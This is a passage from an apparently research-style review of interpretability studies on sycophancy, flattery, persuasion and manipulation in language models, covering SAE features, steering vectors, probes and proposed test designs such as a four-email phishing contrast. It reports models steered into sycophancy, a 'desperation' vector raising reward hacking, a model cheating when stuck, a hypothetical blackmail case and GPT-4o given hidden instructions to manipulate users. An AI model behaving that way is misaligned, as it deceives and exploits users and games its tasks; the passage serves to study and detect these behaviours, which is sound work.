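If the trickery feature were active on the letter with invented figures but not on the honest letter, this would be evidence that the feature responds to deceptive argument as well as to stories about deception. The prompt should give the real figures before either letter, so that the model has the information needed to identify the invented ones. This test would cover only manipulation by falsehood. A writer can also manipulate with accurate figures, for example by telling a bereaved parent that opposing the bypass would dishonor their child.

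### Features compared with steering vectors

Someone could also use a steering vector to make a model flatter people or to stop it from doing so. Templeton and colleagues compared the two methods on seven concepts. They built each vector from the middle-layer activations at the last token of one or two examples that showed the concept and one or two that didn't. They tuned each vector's strength by hand, lowering it when the output became nonsense and raising it when nothing meaningful changed.

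The vectors matched the features for gender bias and agreement, but not for sycophancy, secrecy, code errors, self-improving AI or making methamphetamine. The team also couldn't interpret any of the seven vectors from the texts that most activated their directions.

The five failures are weak evidence for two reasons. First, the team chose concepts for which clamping a feature had already worked, so the comparison could not have come out against the features. Second, the team used only one or two examples, which it acknowledges is very few. If the positive example is "Your wisdom is unquestionable, my lord" and the negative is "The bus leaves at noon", the vector will contain lords, buses and times of day as well as flattery. Suppose that each pair's difference is the desired direction plus an unrelated part of typical size $\sigma$, and that the unrelated parts are independent with an average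 of zero. Averaging over $n$ pairs leaves an unrelated part of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so 100 pairs would reduce it to a tenth. More pairs wouldn't remove a difference that they all share, such as a lord in every flattering example. The SAE, by contrast, had already learned its directions from a very large number of activations.

The sycophancy result is also narrow, because the feature tested was for sycophantic praise. "Agreement" was a separate concept, and a simple vector did just as well as the feature for it, so in this small comparison features had an advantage for only one of sycophancy's two forms. The paper doesn't describe the agreement feature further, so it might represent agreeing with a false claim or simply saying yes.

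Later work on other models has not settled whether SAEs steer better than other methods. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) attributes weak results for SAEs, like those in Wu and colleagues' *AxBench* (2025), partly to the choice of features. Some features mainly reflect what the model is reading, while others mainly affect what it writes, and the paper offers a method for finding features that steer well. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) likewise argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. The distinction between reading and writing also matters in Claude 3 Sonnet, where the praise feature clearly affects what the model writes, but no published evidence shows whether the influence feature does.

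Clamping a single feature may also produce unrealistic flattery, since related features probably activate together in ordinary text. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that combining similar features improves steering. For Claude 3 Sonnet, this would mean turning up the praise feature and its nearest neighbors together, each to a level found in ordinary text. The result might be closer to the mild flattery that people fail to notice.

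## Flattery, agreement and sincere praise in open models

Only Anthropic can run experiments on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, but anyone can download Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen models, and SAEs exist for several versions of them. With these models, researchers can test whether a model represents sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and sincere agreement separately.

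In an early experiment, researchers built a sycophancy steering vector for Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, from sycophantic and non-sycophantic multiple-choice answers. When a user said that everyone should eat candy for every meal and asked whether Phi agreed, it answered no. With the vector added, it answered yes and defended candy as part of a balanced diet. The researchers then looked for a few SAE features whose weighted sum came close to the vector. One of the features they found was active on answers (some of them wrong), another on repeated phrases, and a third just after a multiple-choice answer. Steering with this sum reproduced the stated agreement but not the sycophancy. Phi's reply began by agreeing, then called candy for every meal a bad idea in the same sentence.

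Some features from the sycophancy vectors also tracked correct answers. The researchers took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, tried each option in turn, and picked the one on which a feature was strongest. Using a single feature this way gave the correct answer 56.1% of the time. Phi scored 68.8%, and guessing among four options would score 25%. Phi's score is only loosely comparable, because recognizing a correct answer is a different task from choosing one. The features did much worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. In two Gemma models, the researchers found no small set of features that reproduced sycophancy steering. But if a "sycophancy" vector contains a feature that tracks correctness, steering with that vector may change more than sycophancy.

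### Choosing features by label and by degree

Another way to find sycophancy features is to search their labels, as Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) did in a small part of *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, a study of reasoning. They gave six models about 6,000 questions, some with correct answers and some without, and added a suggested answer from either the user or an authority such as a Stanford professor. Each model answered either directly or after writing out its reasoning.

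Reasoning usually made the models less sycophantic. Among the questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly without a suggestion, it switched to the professor's wrong answer 83.9% of the time when answering directly and 20.7% of the time after reasoning. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate rose from 16.0% to 25.1% with reasoning. When the models followed the suggestion, their reasoning often obscured its influence. On factual questions, the reasoning might support one answer and then abruptly conclude with the suggested one. On opinion questions, it tended to include only arguments for the suggested side.

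For three open models, Feng and colleagues also divided the reasoning into ten segments and used Tuned Lens, which translates a middle-layer activation into scores for the next token, to compare the scores of the model's original answer and the suggested one at each point. The model's preference often changed as it reasoned, sometimes from its original answer toward the suggested one and sometimes the opposite way. These changes are more interesting than the preference at the end, which is unsurprising because they sorted the cases by final answer.

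They then searched the SAE feature labels for the keyword "sycophantic" and traced 50 of the matching features in each of the three models, a Qwen, a Gemma and a Llama. The features' activations broadly followed the same trends. They rightly describe this analysis as illustrative rather than independent evidence, because a feature with "sycophantic" in its label may activate on text about courtiers flattering an emperor, as the praise feature in Claude 3 Sonnet does, and a model can give in to a wrong answer about algebra without flattering anyone.

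*Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) selects features with a language model instead of a keyword. The model classifies each feature as related to sycophancy or not, using the feature's label, its top tokens and a definition of sycophancy as putting agreement before honesty. This should catch relevant features whose labels use other words, but it can't correct a misleading label because the model isn't shown how the feature behaves on sycophantic and honest replies.

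In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model write a neutral reply to each prompt and then rewrite it three times, making it more sycophantic each time. They also made three rewrites in the opposite direction. They ran the replies through Llama 3.1 8B and a dictionary of 65,536 features, and kept each feature whose average activation never fell from one level to the next, in either direction from neutral.

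Bohacek and colleagues found features on the sycophantic side whose labels closely resemble the courtly flattery in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary. The labels include "formal honorific salutations across multiple languages", submissive actions in roleplay, and grandiose claims of power. Another label refers to list markers in German and Russian descriptions of qualities. The researchers rate that label inadequate and wrote new labels using their own data. The original label may be wrong, but the feature may also be irrelevant to sycophancy. If every feature's four averages were in random order, one in 24 would pass the test for one side by chance, or about 2,700 features in a dictionary this size. Averaging over many prompts reduces random noise, but it doesn't remove the effect of other properties that increase with each rewrite.

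A feature that responds to heavily rewritten text should rise in both directions from neutral, while a sycophancy feature should rise in only one. Bohacek and colleagues also measured the replies' politeness, hedging, sentiment and length, and found that style changed only modestly while sycophancy ratings from a language model rose steeply. This makes it less likely that the whole series tracks warmth. An individual feature could still respond to the modest change in tone, so each feature would need the same check.

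Bohacek and colleagues report that steering with their features reduced sycophancy more than steering with persona vectors did. Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy, built by an automated process. Bohacek and colleagues object that one vector for a whole trait doesn't show which component of the trait is changing the model's behavior. For example, a sycophancy vector might make a model afraid of conflict or eager to validate people.

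### Features for being spoken to

A model can only flatter if it is addressing someone. Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) study this precondition in *No Matter Who You Are*. They call it addressivity, the quality of being directed at someone, which a reply has and the continuation of a text usually lacks. They looked for addressivity features in the base and instruct versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The base versions only continue text, while the instruct versions have been trained further to act as assistants.

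They changed one cue while keeping the content the same. The cues were the instruction ("Respond to what the user says" or "Continue the following text"), the chat formatting, and whether an opinion belonged to the user or to someone else, such as a friend. For each cue, they averaged every feature's activation over the model's output and selected the feature that increased most and the one that decreased most. They steered the model by adding a feature's direction at every token.

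Varying the instruction had the strongest effects. In the table, the "reply" feature is the one more active when the instruction called for a reply, and the "continuation" feature is the one more active when it called for more text. The second measure is how much more often the model validated a poster's feelings or perspective than human commenters did, on posts where others had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

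| Instruct model and measure | Unsteered | Reply feature | Continuation feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: correct answers abandoned when challenged | 75.5% | 85.1% | 73.5% |
| Gemma: excess validation, in percentage points | 50.2 | 81.0 | 41.2 |
| Gemma: turns before changing sides in a debate | 3.18 | 2.39 | 3.76 |
| Llama: correct answers abandoned when challenged | 72.1% | 75.4% | 67.0% |
| Llama: excess validation, in percentage points | 50.0 | 62.3 | 25.4 |
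| Llama: turns before changing sides in a debate | 2.77 | 2.17 | 3.46 |

Across all three cues, 58 of 60 comparisons in the instruct version of Gemma and 54 of 60 in the instruct version of Llama were statistically significant in the expected direction. (Two of Llama's six features were the same, so ten of its comparisons appear twice.) Random features at the same layer and strength had no such effect. In the base models, steering had the expected effect in none of Gemma's 32 comparisons and four of Llama's 32.

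Steering strength may explain part of the difference between base and instruct models. Sun and colleagues chose each strength separately, using 70 for the reply feature in the instruct version of Gemma but no more than 7 for any feature in the base version. However, Gemma's pronoun features worked in the instruct version at a strength of only 5. The team also used one feature from the base model in both versions. On MMLU questions, it widened the gap between the scores for agreeing and disagreeing with a wrong answer by 5.22 in the instruct version and slightly narrowed it in the base version. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that training a model to be an assistant links being spoken to with being sycophantic.

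Sun and colleagues also trained two Gemma base models on conversations in which the user's role was named "John". The resulting models were about as sycophantic toward people with other names, so they hadn't learned to please John in particular.

The evidence that the addressivity features act through a sycophancy feature is weaker. The team chose the sycophancy feature by comparing replies in which the model gave in with replies in which it didn't, and taking the feature with the largest difference. But on the MMLU questions the sycophantic reply was always "Yes" and the other was always "No", so the feature might represent the word "yes", as the features from Phi's sycophancy vector may have. This is a particular concern for Llama, because its chosen feature comes from the last layer, where activations are close to the choice of the next word. A simple control would be to reword half the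 questions so that the sycophantic answer is "No", for example, "Am I wrong to think the answer is B?"

### What else changes when a model agrees with a falsehood

The word "yes" is only one of the things that can get mixed into a sycophancy direction. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, use arithmetic problems and simple factual claims to separate agreement from correctness. Suppose that someone states an answer to 18 − 12 and asks the model what it thinks. There are four basic cases:

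| Case | User's answer | Model's answer | Model agrees | Model's answer is false | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 5 | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Genuine agreement | 6 | 6 | Yes | No | No |
| Correct disagreement | 5 | 6 | No | No | Yes |
| Incorrect disagreement | 6 | 5 | No | Yes | No |

Any two of these cases differ in exactly two of the last three columns, so comparing two cases can't isolate a single column. Many sycophancy vectors come from contrasting the first case with the third, so they may track agreement, falsehood or a mixture. Contrasting sycophantic with genuine agreement removes agreement from the difference, but the resulting vector may track only whether the answer is false or whether the user is wrong.

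In a fifth case, the user says 5 and the model says 4, so they disagree and both are wrong. This differs from sycophantic agreement only in the disagreement, so a direction that is equally active on both is tracking errors. Researchers can't vary falsehood alone in the same way while the model agrees, because agreeing with a false claim means saying something false. To control for falsehood, they could instead measure a candidate direction on false statements in text with no user to please, such as an encyclopedia entry that gives the wrong capital of Peru.

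### Sincere and sycophantic agreement

Vennemeyer and colleagues used nine datasets and five models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least 80% of 50 samples and for which it clearly favored the correct answer over any alternative. They then built steering vectors for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise by contrasting the replies that showed each behavior with all the others.

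AUROC measures how well each direction picks out its behavior. It is the chance that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In Qwen3-30B, the two agreement directions scored between about 0.6 and 0.8 in layers 5 to 15, where they mostly separated agreement from disagreement. By layers 20 to 30, they separated sycophantic from genuine agreement almost perfectly, with scores above 0.97.

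Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Between the sycophantic and genuine agreement directions, it also changed, falling from about 0.99 in the early layers to 0.07 by layer 25, then rising somewhat from layer 30. The praise direction stayed close to a right angle with both, and the general pattern was the same in the other four models.

To test whether models use these directions, they steered three models along each one. The table shows the average change in percentage points in the target behavior over all layers, with the largest change in either of the other two behaviors in brackets.

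| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

Steering one behavior left the others almost unchanged in the Qwen models and mostly unchanged in Llama. On harder questions from TruthfulQA, steering had much smaller effects. Without steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation 49.8% of the time. Steering strongly along the sycophantic direction raised this to 52.7%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 45.3%. Genuine agreement also changed little.

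These results rule out the simplest theory, that a model has one agreement signal and is sycophantic when the signal is too strong. They don't show that it has a special representation of sycophancy. Suppose that the model represents only the three general properties in the table of cases, using a vector $\mathbf{a}$ for agreement, $\mathbf{r}$ for a false reply and $\mathbf{u}$ for a user who is wrong, and that these simply add up. If the four cases are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three from each kind of agreement gives

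$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{syc}} = \tfrac{2}{3}(\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{r} + \mathbf{u}), \qquad \mathbf{w}_{\text{gen}} = \tfrac{2}{3}(\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{r} - \mathbf{u})$$

and, if the three vectors are at right angles,

$$\cos(\mathbf{w}_{\text{syc}}, \mathbf{w}_{\text{gen}}) = \frac{\|\mathbf{a}\|^2 - \|\mathbf{r}\|^2 - \|\mathbf{u}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{a}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{r}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{u}\|^2}$$

In an early layer that represents agreement but not yet truth, $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{u}$ are zero and the cosine is 1. As later layers represent truth more strongly, the cosine falls, reaching 0 when truth and agreement have equal weight. This matches the measured drop from 0.99 to 0.07 and doesn't require a feature for sycophancy.

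The same account would also explain the selective steering. Adding $\mathbf{w}_{\text{syc}}$ pushes the model toward agreeing and toward saying something false. Both pushes favor the user's answer when the user is wrong, but they oppose each other when the user is right, so genuine agreement changes little. One could test this by building a truth direction from statements with no user present, removing it from the activations, and checking whether sycophantic and genuine agreement can still be separated. Vennemeyer and colleagues removed the directions for the other behaviors in this way, but not a general truth direction, and they leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception.

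Their examples also differ from ordinary sycophancy. After they had filtered for knowledge, the unsteered model almost never agreed with a false claim, so most of the sycophantic replies used to derive the directions must have been supplied text rather than its own output. The directions may capture how a model processes a sycophantic exchange that it reads. The steering results show that the directions also affect what the model writes, but not that they are active when it writes sycophantic replies without steering.

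In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied the models' own replies. In their conversations, a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant corrects the claim or stays neutral, and the user pushes back. The model then writes a reply that either gives in or stands firm. The opinion conversations help control for falsehood, because endorsing an opinion isn't a factual error.

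Probes trained on factual sycophancy were tested on opinions, and vice versa. In Gemma 3 12B, the probe trained on factual sycophancy scored 0.91 on opinions, nearly as high as the 0.93 of a probe trained on opinions, so it can't have been tracking mainly falsehood. In Llama 3.1 8B, the factual probe scored 0.61 on opinions, compared with 0.92 for the opinion probe, so it may well rely on falsehood or on something else that opinions lack. The steering vectors followed the same pattern, with a cosine similarity between the factual and opinion vectors of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama.

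Baez and colleagues reduced sycophancy in Llama more with separate vectors for factual and opinion sycophancy than with one combined vector. Without spoiling too many replies, the combined vector lowered the rates to 11% for factual sycophancy and 14% for opinion sycophancy, while the separate vectors lowered them to 9% and 7%. A combined vector can still work, as persona vectors do, because a direction built from mixed examples usually overlaps with each of its components.

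Neither kind of conversation includes a control in which the assistant makes a mistake, the user corrects it, and the assistant accepts the correction. Every sycophantic reply involves a change of position, so a direction for changing one's mind would do well on all of these tests, at least in Gemma. A detector that is also active when the assistant accepts a valid correction would wrongly flag that reply as sycophantic.

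### Sincere and sycophantic praise

The evidence that praise is separate from agreement is stronger than the evidence that sycophantic praise is separate from sincere praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues treated all the praise in their 2025 data as sycophantic, because praise has no correct answer to check it against. To make the praise clearly excessive, they had users introduce themselves as mathematics professors and then ask for something like 18 − 12, and a reply might call the professor brilliant. The control replies included remarks such as "That's a passable question", so the praise direction must respond to more than the presence of a comment about the user, but it may respond equally to deserved compliments.

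The measure of steered praise is also narrow. The model completed the words "you are" with an adjective, and a classifier judged whether the result was positive. This shows that the direction can make a model more complimentary, but not whether it would make the model overpraise a weak essay.

In a follow-up, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, propose a way to measure when praise is excessive. Let $V$ be the quality of what someone has contributed and $E$ the quality expected of that person, both between 0 and 1. The amount of praise warranted is

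$$W = \alpha\,\sigma\big(\beta_0 + \beta_1 (V - E)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and the constants are fitted to human judgments. The excess is the amount of praise given, $P$, minus $W$, or zero if $W$ is larger. The full method does this separately for praise of the person, the effort and the result.

Suppose a five-year-old and an engineer both solve a simple sum, so $V = 1$, and $E$ is 0.2 for the child and 1 for the engineer. With the invented constants $\alpha = 1$, $\beta_0 = 0$ and $\beta_1 = 4$, the warranted praise is about 0.96 for the child and 0.5 for the engineer. A "Great work!" that scores 0.8 is fine for the child but exceeds the warranted praise for the engineer by 0.3.

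By this measure, 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 15.1% from GPT-5.4 contained sycophantic praise. The rate varied widely by subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 0.3% on chemistry questions and 41.9% on moral reasoning questions, which often have no answer to check. A praise direction built from arithmetic examples is therefore based on the kind of task where models overpraise least.

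The study measures replies rather than activations, but its examples suggest how to test a praise direction. One could give the child and the engineer exactly the same reply, either "Great work!" or the neutral "That's correct", and record how active the direction is at the end of it. If $s$ is that activation, the quantity to look at is

$$D = \big[s_{\text{engineer, praise}} - s_{\text{engineer, neutral}}\big] - \big[s_{\text{child, praise}} - s_{\text{child, neutral}}\big]$$

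The neutral replies remove any difference that comes from talking to an engineer rather than a child. If $D$ is clearly positive over many pairs, the direction responds to more than the words of praise, and may track whether the person has earned them. If $D$ is near zero, the direction tracks praise in general, or perhaps just warmth. A reply such as "I'm sorry you've had such a tiring day" would help distinguish praise from warmth, because it is warm but doesn't praise anyone.

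## Reasoned argument, emotional appeal and pressure

Besides flattery, a persuader can give reasons, appeal to feelings or apply pressure. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) used probes, not an SAE, to look for signs of the different kinds of appeal in a model's activations. Because a probe learns whatever separates its labeled examples, its success shows that the activations contain that information, but not that an SAE would have a feature for it.

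### Probes for persuasion

GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, about 100 for each label, in which one speaker tries to persuade another. Jaipersaud and colleagues ran them through Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, and trained the probes on its activations at layer 26. One probe predicts whether the target is persuaded. Five others each predict one of the target's "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion or agreeableness. Another classifies the persuader's strategy as a logical, emotional or credibility appeal. Llama only read the conversations, so the results concern how a model recognizes persuasion and don't show what happens inside a model that is persuading someone.

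They tested the probes on two other collections of conversations. DailyPersuasion contains conversations written by GPT-4, typically ten turns long. In PersuasionforGood, people tried to persuade others to donate some of their pay for the study to the charity Save the Children, usually over about 20 turns. For comparison, they also prompted Llama itself and GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, with the same questions.

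On DailyPersuasion, the success probe classified 91% of the target's individual replies correctly and 95% of whole conversations. Always answering "persuaded" would have scored slightly higher on whole conversations, because about 97% of them seem to have been successes. That share comes from the results of another version of the probe, trained on single turns. It scored 97% on whole conversations with 100% recall and 97% precision, which implies that it labelled practically every conversation a success. The 91% is better evidence because the individual replies were split about evenly.

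The conversations between people are a harder test. The probe's AUROC was highest around turns 8 to 12, when people usually said whether they would donate, and prompting Llama worked best at about the same point. Both did worse on the greetings at the start and the goodbyes at the end. Most of the original conversations had ended in a donation, so the team had GPT-4.1 write more conversations in which the persuasion failed. If its refusals are blunter than real ones, they would have made the test easier.

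The success probe seems to respond mainly to the target saying yes. Deleting "No" or "Not" from a refusal strongly affected its output, and after one refusal its estimate of success rose when the speakers wished each other a nice day. Even a perfect success probe would group conversations by outcome, so it would not separate lies and pressure from honest persuasion. In one successful conversation, the persuader claims to be a member of the charity and the administrator of the study, which was probably a lie because both speakers were participants. In a failed one, the persuader pressures the target by saying that one of the children is their own and that 100% of the money helps children, while a persuader in another conversation puts the share at 86%.

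The strategy probe comes closer to measuring the difference between argument and pressure, but the evidence for it is weaker. GPT-4 and a human annotator often disagreed about which strategy a persuader was using, with a kappa of 0.33, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Jaipersaud and colleagues therefore didn't report the probe's accuracy on these labels. Instead, they averaged its estimates over many conversations at each turn and compared the averages with those of GPT-4.1 Nano. At most turns, the probe's averages were closer to GPT-4.1 Nano's than those from prompting Llama. However, the probe's average would still be right if it mistook an emotional conversation for a logical one and a logical one for an emotional one. GPT-4.1 Nano is also an imperfect reference, since it may have counted greetings as emotional appeals.

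Even a perfect strategy probe wouldn't separate honest from dishonest persuasion. The false claim to be an administrator is a credibility appeal, and so is a link to a charity's audited accounts. Describing a famine to a potential donor is an emotional appeal, but an accurate description also gives the donor a good reason to help. A pension seller can correctly calculate returns from an invented rate, and the probe should label this a logical appeal.

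Personality matters for manipulation because con artists benefit from knowing who is easily led. No method was consistently best at predicting personality. The probes did slightly better than prompting on extraversion but worse on conscientiousness and agreeableness. In one conversation, the agreeableness score dropped sharply when the target asked for more information, a reasonable request from someone asked to give money to a stranger. In both collections, emotional appeals tended to occur in conversations with extraverted targets. Jaipersaud and colleagues advise caution about this pattern because extraversion is hard to predict from text. The extraversion and emotional-appeal scores also come from probes on the same activations, so a chatty conversation might raise both.

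A model can also be the target of persuasion. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) examines what happens inside a model when persuasive text makes it switch from the right answer to a wrong one on a multiple-choice question. Attention heads in early layers pick up persuasive keywords and change the activations for the answer options along a single direction. This redirects a few middle-layer heads, which copy whichever option they attend to. The evidence is stronger than a probe's because the researchers intervened on these parts and observed the effect on the answer. If keywords start the process, a sound argument and a bluff in similar words might work equally well. One could test this by using the same keywords to argue for the correct option after the model has chosen a wrong one.

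### Representing an emotion and exploiting one

Emotional pressure requires some grasp of emotion, which models clearly have. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) used SAEs for two model families, including Llama 3 8B. The SAEs' emotion features predicted how people rate the feelings in text in several languages, and steering with these features changed the emotions the models expressed. But a hospice nurse and a romance scammer both need to recognize grief, so emotion features alone don't indicate manipulation.

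In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using steering vectors rather than an SAE. According to Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, they chose 171 emotions, had Claude write stories depicting each one, and derived a direction for each emotion from the model's activations. The directions are arranged roughly as people arrange emotions, by pleasantness and intensity. Each direction is active when its emotion is relevant at that point in the text, whether the emotion belongs to a fictional character, the user or the model.

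A fear vector could be active whether Claude is reading a threat, writing one or comforting someone who received one, so such vectors are a poor guide to manipulation on their own.

Steering the model by adding the "desperation" vector increased reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing it. The model's writing showed no sign of desperation. Subtracting the "calm" vector also increased reward hacking, but the writing then contained words in capitals, unfinished sentences and open statements that the model meant to cheat. So an internal change can make a model behave worse without a noticeable change in tone.

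Steering a model toward an emotion is different from making it exploit someone else's emotions. Blackmail, for example, works through the victim's fear. If adding the desperation vector made a model more likely to blackmail an executive, the vector might have changed only how the model represents its own predicament, not how it represents the executive. To study exploitation, one could weaken the fear vector only at tokens about the executive and see whether the threat becomes less well tailored to the executive. Sycophancy raises a similar problem, since a model steered toward affection might become warmer without becoming less honest.

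Peiris questions whether the vectors represent emotions at all. They might instead track situations that people describe in emotional language, such as having no options left. In Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, the desperation signal rose while the model was stuck and fell when it found a way forward, even if that meant cheating. Both interpretations can explain this. The emotional interpretation has more trouble explaining why vectors for paranoia and perfectionism both made the model more careful about destructive actions, since perfectionism is a personality trait. Peiris is right that stories about an emotion also contain the situations that cause it, so vectors built from them can't separate the two. The argument from the lack of visible desperation in the model's replies is less convincing, because a representation might affect a decision without affecting the tone of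 the reply. On either interpretation, monitoring for strong emotions could miss a con artist who stays calm.

A better way to study exploitation is to keep the user's emotion the same and vary the assistant's aim. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) did this in an experiment with 1,035 people who asked GPT-4o for advice on everyday matters such as loneliness, savings and privacy. GPT-4o had a hidden harmful incentive in some conversations, such as making the person dependent on it, a hidden prosocial incentive in others, and no hidden incentive in the rest. Some versions also used the person's profile. Both kinds of incentive came with instructions to use manipulative tactics, so comparing them varies the goal while keeping the general approach similar.

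The study measured beliefs and didn't examine activations, but the team has released the dataset, so anyone could run the conversations through an open model. A loneliness feature should be active whenever a lonely person asks for help, while a feature for exploiting loneliness should be more active when the assistant presents itself as the only one who understands than when it suggests calling a friend. A feature that fits the second pattern might still represent dependence as a topic, so the test would also need conversations in which the assistant warns people against depending on chatbots.

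### What the manipulation datasets label

Training a probe for manipulation requires labeled examples, and a natural source is *MentalManip* (2024), a collection of film dialogues. *MentalManip* reports that GPT-4 Turbo wrongly classified 312 of 899 harmless dialogues (35%) as manipulative. In the paper's earlier trials with ChatGPT and GPT-4, the false positives tended to involve profanity and other general toxicity. A probe could likewise mistake rudeness for manipulation, so its test set should include dialogues in which friends swear at each other and dialogues in which the manipulator is polite.

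Propaganda datasets have a different limitation. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (2019) covers 18 techniques, including appeals to fear and to authority, chosen because annotators can identify them without looking anything up. An appeal to fear therefore gets the same label whether or not the danger is real. A probe trained on these labels would learn the form of the appeal, so it might well be active on the nursery's honest email about a gas leak.

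A limited search found no study that probes activations or SAE features on *MentalManip* or for propaganda techniques, guilt-tripping or gaslighting (making someone doubt their own memory or judgment), though one may exist. Most of the work is on text classification. For example, *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) trains small models on extra examples and explanations from larger ones, and the small models then approach or beat the larger models' accuracy. High accuracy doesn't show whether a model relies on emotional leverage, rudeness or something else to classify manipulation.

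For *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had each of 13 models advise a simulated user in 1,000 scenarios, then scored the conversations for 15 strategies, including false urgency and emotional blackmail. Flat denial of facts, the crudest form of gaslighting, never appeared in the 13,000 conversations, but subtler attempts to change how the user saw a situation were fairly common. Researchers studying flat denial in a model's own replies may therefore have to prompt for it, and the resulting activations might partly reflect the prompt.

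In *CogManip*, emotional blackmail was rare but had the strongest link to the user giving in, with a correlation of −0.81 between its score and the user's resistance. The correlation for false urgency was −0.59. These figures may be unreliable because GPT-4o both played the user and, in a different configuration, judged the conversations. A judge that gives a high score for blackmail may also be more likely to give a low score for resistance. In the DeepMind experiment with real people, by contrast, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief, though they were among the most frequent cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted.

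Detecting manipulation is a different task from predicting whether it will succeed. Shen and colleagues applied prompts from earlier detection frameworks to their conversations and compared the scores with how far people's beliefs moved. Scores from the *MentalManip* prompt had a correlation of −0.02 with the size of the change. Only a general rating of persuasiveness had a statistically significant correlation, at 0.14. A feature could therefore detect manipulation accurately and still be active on many conversations that did not change people's beliefs.

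### A test with four emails

Phishing emails are often urgent and routine bank notices are mostly calm, so a feature that tracks only urgency can look like a fraud detector. To distinguish urgency from fraud, a test needs four kinds of email: genuine urgent warnings, genuine calm notices, urgent scams and calm scams.

The emails should be as alike as possible. The urgent ones could read:

> A payment of $900 will leave your account at noon today. To stop it, ring Brindle Bank on 555 0142 now.

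And the calm ones:

> A payment of $900 left your account last week, as you asked. For a receipt, ring Brindle Bank on 555 0142 whenever it suits you.

The scam emails are identical to the genuine ones except that they give the number 555 0197. Before each email, the model reads the same note, which explains that 555 0142 is the bank's only number and that fraudsters answer 555 0197. Every email ends with the same sign-off, and the feature's activation is read at its last token, so a difference in activation can't come from the last word.

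The sum of money is the same throughout because stakes are another property a feature might track. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes for this property on Llama 3.3 70B. The stakes aren't perfectly matched, since the recipient of an urgent email can still save the $900. But this difference is the same for genuine emails and scams, so it can't make a stakes feature look like a deception feature.

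The activations below are invented, for three possible features.

| Email | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, urgent | 8.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Genuine, calm | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Scam, urgent | 8.5 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Scam, calm | 1.2 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

Feature A differs by 7.5 between an urgent scam and a calm genuine notice, and features B and C differ by 5.9 each. On this comparison alone, feature A looks like the best scam detector of the three.

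With all four emails, one can calculate the effect of urgency $U$, the effect of deception $D$, and the interaction $I$, which measures how much more urgency matters in a scam than in a genuine email. Writing $s$ for the activation, with subscripts for genuine or scam and urgent or calm,

$$U = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{GU} + s_{SU}) - (s_{GC} + s_{SC})\big]$$

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{SU} + s_{SC}) - (s_{GU} + s_{GC})\big]$$

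$$I = (s_{SU} - s_{SC}) - (s_{GU} - s_{GC})$$

| Quantity | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency, $U$ | 7.2 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Deception, $D$ | 0.3 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Interaction, $I$ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5.6 |

Feature A tracks urgency, so it would also flag every genuine fraud warning. Feature B tracks something about the scams whether or not they are urgent. Feature C is active only when an email is both urgent and a scam, so it misses calm scams. Its deception effect of 3.0 would look respectable on its own, but the interaction shows that the effect depends on urgency. One set of emails proves little, and a real test would need hundreds of sets with different senders, requests and wording.

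Feature B might still respond to something trivial, such as the digits "0197". Swapping the two numbers in the note can rule this out. The wording of every email stays the same, but the genuine emails become scams and vice versa. If feature B then responds to the other set of emails, their wording can't explain it.

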